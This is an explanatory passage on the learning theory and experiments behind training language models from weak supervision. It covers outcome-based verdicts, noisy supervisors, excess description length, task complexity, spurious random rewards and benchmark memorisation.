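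A trainer can also use verdicts on final answers to score individual steps, by having the student complete the same partial solution many times. If 30% of completions that start just before a step pass, and 60% of those that start just after it pass, the step's score is the difference, 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that training on these differences favours the same behaviour as training on the true scores, whereas using the 60% itself as the step's score can favour worse behaviour. If only one completion in a million passes, however, the trainer would probably see none pass from either starting point.

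### When every step has to be right

The switch example becomes much harder if the judge reports only whether all 20 switches are right. A random attempt then passes once in 1,048,576 times, although C is still 2. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that with this kind of verdict, any student may need on the order of 2^T attempts, even if C stays constant.

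When the learner sees only the sum of the step scores, they prove that the number of attempts grows as T⁴/ε², a factor of T more than when it sees each step's score. Doubling the number of steps T from 20 to 40 therefore multiplies the number of attempts by 16 with totals and by about a million with pass-or-fail verdicts.

This agrees with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because their final verdict is a sum. A pass-or-fail verdict can also be written as a sum if the situation includes whether all earlier steps were right and only the last step earns a score. But just one in 524,288 random attempts reaches the last step without an error, so C is again exponential.

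*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives another reason why final verdicts may carry little information about early steps. Later steps can blur the difference between a good start and a bad one. If each step preserves a share η of the signal, the number of attempts needed to evaluate a step k places before the end grows as (1/η)^k. In an example with 10,000 attempts, a final test provides useful information about the last 47 steps if η is 0.85 and about the last 72 if η is 0.90. With η = 0.85, doubling the number of attempts adds only about four steps. Repeated attempts from the same starting point help even less if their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of them can provide more information than 10 independent attempts.

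Ren and Xie study a fixed set of collected attempts, but the results are similar when the student can make new attempts as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that final and step scores are almost equivalent under a related coverage condition, but finds an exponential gap between the two in some problems without it.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

The theorems on chains assume that the right rule generated every training chain. If a weak supervisor writes the chains using another rule in F, the guarantee applies to the supervisor's rule instead. With 2^100 possible rules and 1,450 chains, the student very probably agrees with the supervisor on at least 95% of answers, so if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right at most 65% of the time.

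If the supervisor makes random errors, there may be no rule that fits all its chains. The student then has to look for the rule that fits best, and the standard bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For 2^100 rules, the bound rises from about 1,450 examples to about 58,400. Even then, it only guarantees that the student predicts the supervisor's answers almost as well as the best rule in F, which may not be the true rule if the errors are systematic.

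In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) consider students that only have to do about as well as an imperfect supervisor. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations again grows with 1/ε². If the student can give two or more answers and only the best one counts, the number grows with 1/ε instead, which at ε = 0.05 reduces the factor from 400 to 20. In practice, someone still has to recognise the best answer.

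Theorems about learning from verdicts also require reliable scores. Ren and Xie allow the total scores to be noisy as long as they are right on average. A judge that consistently misses a certain kind of error doesn't meet this condition.

### When many answers are correct

Joshi and colleagues' model allows only one right answer for each prompt. This suits yes-or-no questions, but a valid proof would count as wrong if it differed from the supervisor's. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that when a prompt has several right answers, demonstrations can be much less useful than verdicts.

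In one of their examples, there are three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. Under most of the rules, 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. Under one exceptional rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A student needs only a single verdict on answer 1. If 1 passes, it can always answer 1, and if 1 fails, it can always answer 2.

Now suppose the supervisor instead gives demonstrations that show only the answers 2 and 3. These fit both the exceptional rule and one of the others. Answering 1 would always be wrong under the exceptional rule, and answering 2 or 3 would be right only about half the time under the others if the correct choice follows no pattern that carries over to new prompts. Each demonstration can carry one bit, like a verdict, but the student can't learn which answer is safe even from unlimited demonstrations.

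When learning from demonstrations is possible, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as (1/ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers to any prompt. At ε = 0.05, this factor is 400 for two correct answers and 8,000 for three. For the earlier example of a theorem with 2^5,990 correct proofs, the bound is far too large to be useful.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a better bound when the rule that determines which answers are correct comes from a limited set. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, however the supervisor chooses among correct answers. Ordinary training, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail in this setting, so the result relies on a different learning method. That method guarantees only that the student answers nearly as well as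 its supervisor.

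## How much the student already holds from pre-training

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and its labels are 75% accurate with random errors. Each label carries 0.189 bits about the review's true class, so together they carry 189 bits. A student that classified 90% of the same reviews correctly would have at least 531 bits about their classes. No training method can produce such a student if the reviews' classes are unrelated to one another and the labels are the student's only source of information about them.

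This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, which holds that processing a message can't add to what it reveals about something else. For a student that learns about the truth only through labels,

I(truth; trained student) ≤ I(truth; labels),

where I stands for mutual information.

A student can still beat its supervisor by pooling labels. If three independent labels for the same review are each 75% accurate, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. But a supervisor usually labels each input only once, so the student has to pool labels across inputs, which requires a rule that connects them. If the student starts with a list of 1,000 rules, one of which determines the classes of all 1,000 reviews, it needs only 10 more bits to identify that rule, and the 189 bits in the labels are plenty. The list already supplies the other 990 of the 1,000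 bits, because it narrows the 2^1,000 possible ways of marking the reviews to 1,000.

Pre-training is the main source of such knowledge. For a pre-trained student the limit becomes

I(truth; trained student) ≤ I(truth; pre-training data) + I(truth; labels, given the pre-training data).

A student that beats its supervisor has therefore pooled many noisy labels, drawn on its prior, or done both.

The inequality limits learning much less in mathematics, where the question already determines the answer, just as the digits of a 300-digit number determine whether it is prime. A student may lack the ability to compute the answer, and Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that training can improve this ability without adding any Shannon information. The inequality limits what a student can learn about facts that someone has to observe, but not what it can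 work out for itself.

### A theory of the head start

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified problem in which training on labels fails without pre-training. The correct output depends only on how far the input lies along one direction in a d-dimensional space. The supervisor uses a roughly correct direction. The student starts from its own direction and adjusts it slightly after each label.

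In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any other, so a student that starts in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions is typically about 89.4 degrees from the truth. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, when the output has no simple linear or quadratic trend, training on a number of labels proportional to the dimension d leaves the student about as far from the truth as it began, even if every label is correct. The student therefore ends up worse than its weak supervisor.

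They model pre-training as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the truth, the student starts in a region where the average update pulls it closer. Provided that the supervisor's bias and the step size are small enough, the student stays in the region, and the limit on its squared distance from the truth falls towards

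7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

Here δ sets the step size, G measures the random variation between updates, μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ measures how much the supervisor's errors distort that pull. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but more labels from the same supervisor don't reduce the second.

The theorem doesn't directly compare the student with its supervisor, and its bound can establish an improvement only over a supervisor whose direction is outside the region. If the supervisor's direction is inside, the same analysis limits the supervisor's squared distance from the truth to at most φ²/μ², which is at most half the student's limit. The proof guarantees only a small region, reaching 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth in three examples, although in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

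Yao and colleagues also tested real models, using 154 pre-training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. The supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters, and the task was to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless. For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student was no more accurate than its supervisor. Later checkpoints did better, until accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

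A checkpoint's success depended closely on how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal features. For Pythia on harmlessness, this explained about 90% of the variation. This is not very surprising, since the student was itself a linear layer on top of frozen features. The experiments covered only preference judgments, and Yao and colleagues leave mathematical reasoning and programming to future work. They also acknowledge that in other theories, gains can arise without pre-training, for instance through strong regularization.

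### Excess description length

Excess description length, or EDL, measures how much of the information in a set of labels a student has absorbed in a form that helps on new examples. Donoway and colleagues define it through the following procedure:

1. Before training on each label, record its surprisal under the student's current predictions.
2. Train on the label, move on to the next one, and add up the surprisals over the first pass through the data.
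3. Finish training, with further passes if needed.
4. Measure the final student's average surprisal at new labels from the same source, multiply it by the number of training labels, and subtract the result from the sum.

As a formula,

EDL = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ − n × L,

where pᵢ is the probability the student gave to label i just before training on it, and L is the final student's average surprisal at a new label.

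Suppose a student trains on five film reviews.

| Review | Probability given to its label beforehand | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.74 bits |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.32 bits |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| Total | | 2.36 bits |

If the final student assigns 95% probability to the correct label of every new review, encoding each label takes 0.074 bits, or 0.37 bits for five. The EDL is then 2.36 − 0.37, or about 2 bits.

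The sum in the table is the length of an actual message. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of the untrained student and the same five reviews, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes each label using the student's current predictions, and both train their copies on it before she sends the next. With efficient coding, Bob obtains the trained student after receiving about 2.36 bits, even if it has billions of parameters. EDL subtracts from this sum the uncertainty that would remain about five new labels.

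The coin-toss labels mentioned earlier have an EDL of zero because its two parts are equal, at one bit per toss. The EDL can also be negative. If the student memorizes a thousand tosses and becomes 90% confident in its guesses about new ones, encoding each new label takes 1.74 bits on average, and the EDL is −737 bits.

The new labels in step 4 come from the same source as the training labels, which may be a weak supervisor. In the earlier example, the supervisor mislabels every long review, and a student that learns this error predicts the new labels perfectly. EDL then counts the error as absorbed information, even though it makes the student wrong about 10% of reviews. Measuring how much the student has learned about the truth would require correct test labels.

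### Learning a format and learning an ability

Suppose each training example is a multiplication problem with an answer from 0 to 127, and that the student must write "The answer is" before the number. The phrase takes 20 bits the first time and almost none after that. A student that can't multiply needs 7 bits for each number.

After 10 examples, this student has learned the phrase but not multiplication, and its EDL is 20 bits, or 2 bits per example. After 100 examples, the EDL is still 20 bits, or 0.2 bits per example. The bits for the numbers don't count yet, because the student would need just as many for new ones. If it learns to multiply at the thousandth example, it needs no more bits for new numbers, so all 7,000 bits count and the EDL rises to 7 bits per example.

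A student that could already multiply before training might need 7 bits for each of the first three numbers until it identified the task. Including the phrase, its EDL would then be 41 bits, or 4.1 bits per example after 10 examples and 0.04 after 1,000.

Real students learn less abruptly, but Donoway and colleagues still use the change in EDL per example as the dataset grows to separate elicitation from teaching. EDL per example falls in elicitation but can rise for a while in teaching, because the student can't do some tasks until it has learned many parts. If a task depends on 100 facts and each example shows one at random, the student needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, so that early progress on the format doesn't hide this pattern.

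EDL also depends on the training method. For example, a higher learning rate may make the student's early predictions worse but the final student better, which changes both parts of the formula. Students can therefore be compared only if they are all trained with the same method. The definition covers only training on given answers, so it would need to be extended to cover verdicts on the student's own work.

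### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, tests this distinction on language models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model the ability to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more bits. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

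The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that Donoway and colleagues describe in a preview of the experiments. They taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with its usual symbol, and then trained them on a task that needed it. Learning the skill first reduced the information required for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern of EDL changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell almost to zero.

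They also measured how much information small add-ons such as LoRA can absorb before they perform worse than training the whole model. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For the rank-1 add-ons described earlier, with about 3 million parameters, that would be 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and over 3 million for teaching. The teaching limit is of the same order as the result in *Physics of Language Models*, where Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts these limits.

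Limiting the number of trained parameters also limits the information in a change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly selected parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If each parameter has 16 bits, 10 to 100 parameters take 160 to 1,600 bits to store, a similar size to the 208 bits of the 13-parameter result.

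This gap is between the untrained model and the fine-tuned one, with no weak supervisor involved, so it differs from the gap that Burns and colleagues measured. Recovering half of it shows that a small change can bring out an ability, but not that training on imperfect labels would find that change.

### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the size of a change in a way that also covers prompts. They define a task's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. A program that can use a pre-trained model's weights without counting them may be far shorter, and the difference is the information the model contains about the task:

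information in the model = shortest program without it − shortest program with it

This is like the earlier subtraction of selection bits from the bits needed without a student, but for a whole task instead of a single output.

No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the researchers built programs and measured their lengths. Each was a Python script that adapted a model using a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or the parameters of an add-on. Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium ones, and add-ons for the longest. The length of any program that reaches the target is only an upper limit on the complexity, because a shorter one may exist.

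Some of these programs were very short. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, all the models needed somewhat more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores.

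Pre-training made these scores possible, and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, made them much easier to reach. The best program for an Olmo3-7B model with random weights scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best score was 67.6%, with a program of about 5 million bits. On IFEval, pre-training raised the best score from 26.6% to 68.5%, with a program of 25 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference on either test.

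The smaller SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the entire model, to reach its best pre-trained score of 58.4% on GSM8K. After post-training, its best score rose to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tests, because the post-training data for both models included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets.

Such figures depend on the target score. Raising Olmo3-32B's GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4% increased the program length from 4,358 bits to about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ImageNet photograph. Longer programs did not substantially improve the score.

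### Is alignment superficial?

The researchers designed the measure to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They had turned a pre-trained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples.

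Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must be stated relative to a target score. A model can reach a high score with little information even if the last few points require much more, as the figures for Olmo3-32B show.

Training only a model's output layer did little to improve its reasoning on tasks such as GSM8K, so Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) objected that reasoning can't be superficial. But this result doesn't show that the ability was missing, because changing the output layer is a poor way to adapt a model. It led to programs that were neither short nor accurate, while other methods did much better with fewer bits.

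The new measure also corrects an argument for the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is still about 3 billion bits. The whole GSM8K training set used in the experiments takes about 30 million bits, so sending the data and repeating the training would take about a hundredth as many bits as sending the compressed changes.

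These replies make the hypothesis more precise, but they also change its meaning. A short program can teach more than format. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits in a sentence, so a few hundred bits would give a new ability to a student that didn't know it. Nobody can measure the length of the shortest program that solves word problems without a model, so the amount of information in the model remains unknown. The experiments support the claim that many useful changes are small, but they don't establish that every small change only brings out abilities the student already had.

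### Gains from random verdicts

Random verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so they are an extreme test of what a student already has. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of verdict. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

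| What earned a pass during training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training on random verdicts raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different kinds of verdict, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

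Shao and colleagues got much of the same effect without any training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The sentence is only a few words long, so specifying it takes at most about a hundred bits. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model had no useful tendency to reason in code.

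Random verdicts didn't help most other models. Llama and OLMo students improved little or got worse, though correct verdicts still helped OLMo. Qwen2.5-Math's gains were much smaller on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, which are newer than the model's training data. On those problems, the alternatives to correct verdicts changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much a training update can raise a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random verdicts push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restricts the increases more for rare tokens. The student therefore tends to do more of what it already does often. Without clipping, the gains no longer appeared consistently.

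Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They prove that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful learning signal, and they report that random verdicts also improve Llama and QwQ models. They find that clipping makes a student's outputs less varied, but that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They suggest instead that random verdicts harm stronger students less because those students write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

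### Remembered problems

The improvement may also have come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. On a newer benchmark it completed none of the problems, so it had very probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pre-training.

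Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct verdicts improved the student steadily on these problems, while random verdicts made training unstable. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the format of the test. Before this training, the student scored much higher without the chat template than with it, and training brought its score close to that higher level.

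Memory can't explain every result. Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on newly generated word problems. For checkpoints from early in pre-training, neither correct nor random verdicts helped much. For the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which started with an average score of 2.5%, correct verdicts raised the average by 79.5 points and random ones by only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the starting average was 13.5%, and random verdicts raised it by 26.8 points.

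To separate the effect of the student from the effect of its outputs, they then gave both of these later checkpoints the same outputs with the same random verdicts. With outputs from the older checkpoint, the newer one gained 4.5 points on average and the older one 0.6. With outputs from the newer checkpoint, the newer one gained 13.7 and the older one 2.9. Both students had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between them.

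The effect is unreliable. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average change from random verdicts ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verdicts, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Mao and colleagues prove that random verdicts drawn independently of the outputs carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from the student's prior and the information in the prompts.

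A student's score before training is a poor guide to how much it already holds from pre-training. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the word problems, but after training with correct verdicts, the best run reached 8.5% from one and 55% from the other.

### A small change can be hard to find

At the most responsive checkpoint, four of the eight runs with random verdicts ended with scores between 59.0% and 77.5%. Choosing a successful run takes about one selection bit. That bit had to come from the correct answers used in the final test, because the random verdicts contained no information about the truth.

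The other measures also leave out what it took to find the change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the procedure that produced it. That procedure could use a training set with correct solutions, and they compared the resulting programs by their scores on problems with known answers. The 4,358-bit program for Olmo3-32B is about 7,000 times shorter than the 30-million-bit training set. Similarly, the number of parameters in an add-on doesn't show how many correct labels or verdicts it took to set them.

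A weak supervisor may lack even the one bit of information needed to choose the better of two short prompts. Suppose that one prompt leads the student to answer yes-or-no questions truthfully, with 90% accuracy, and another leads it to predict the supervisor's answers, with 95% accuracy. Each prompt takes 100 bits. If the supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the errors are independent, it will agree with the truthful student 58% of the time and with the imitator 95% of the time. If it chooses the prompt that agrees more often with its own answers, it will choose the second, and the student will be right on only 59% of the questions.
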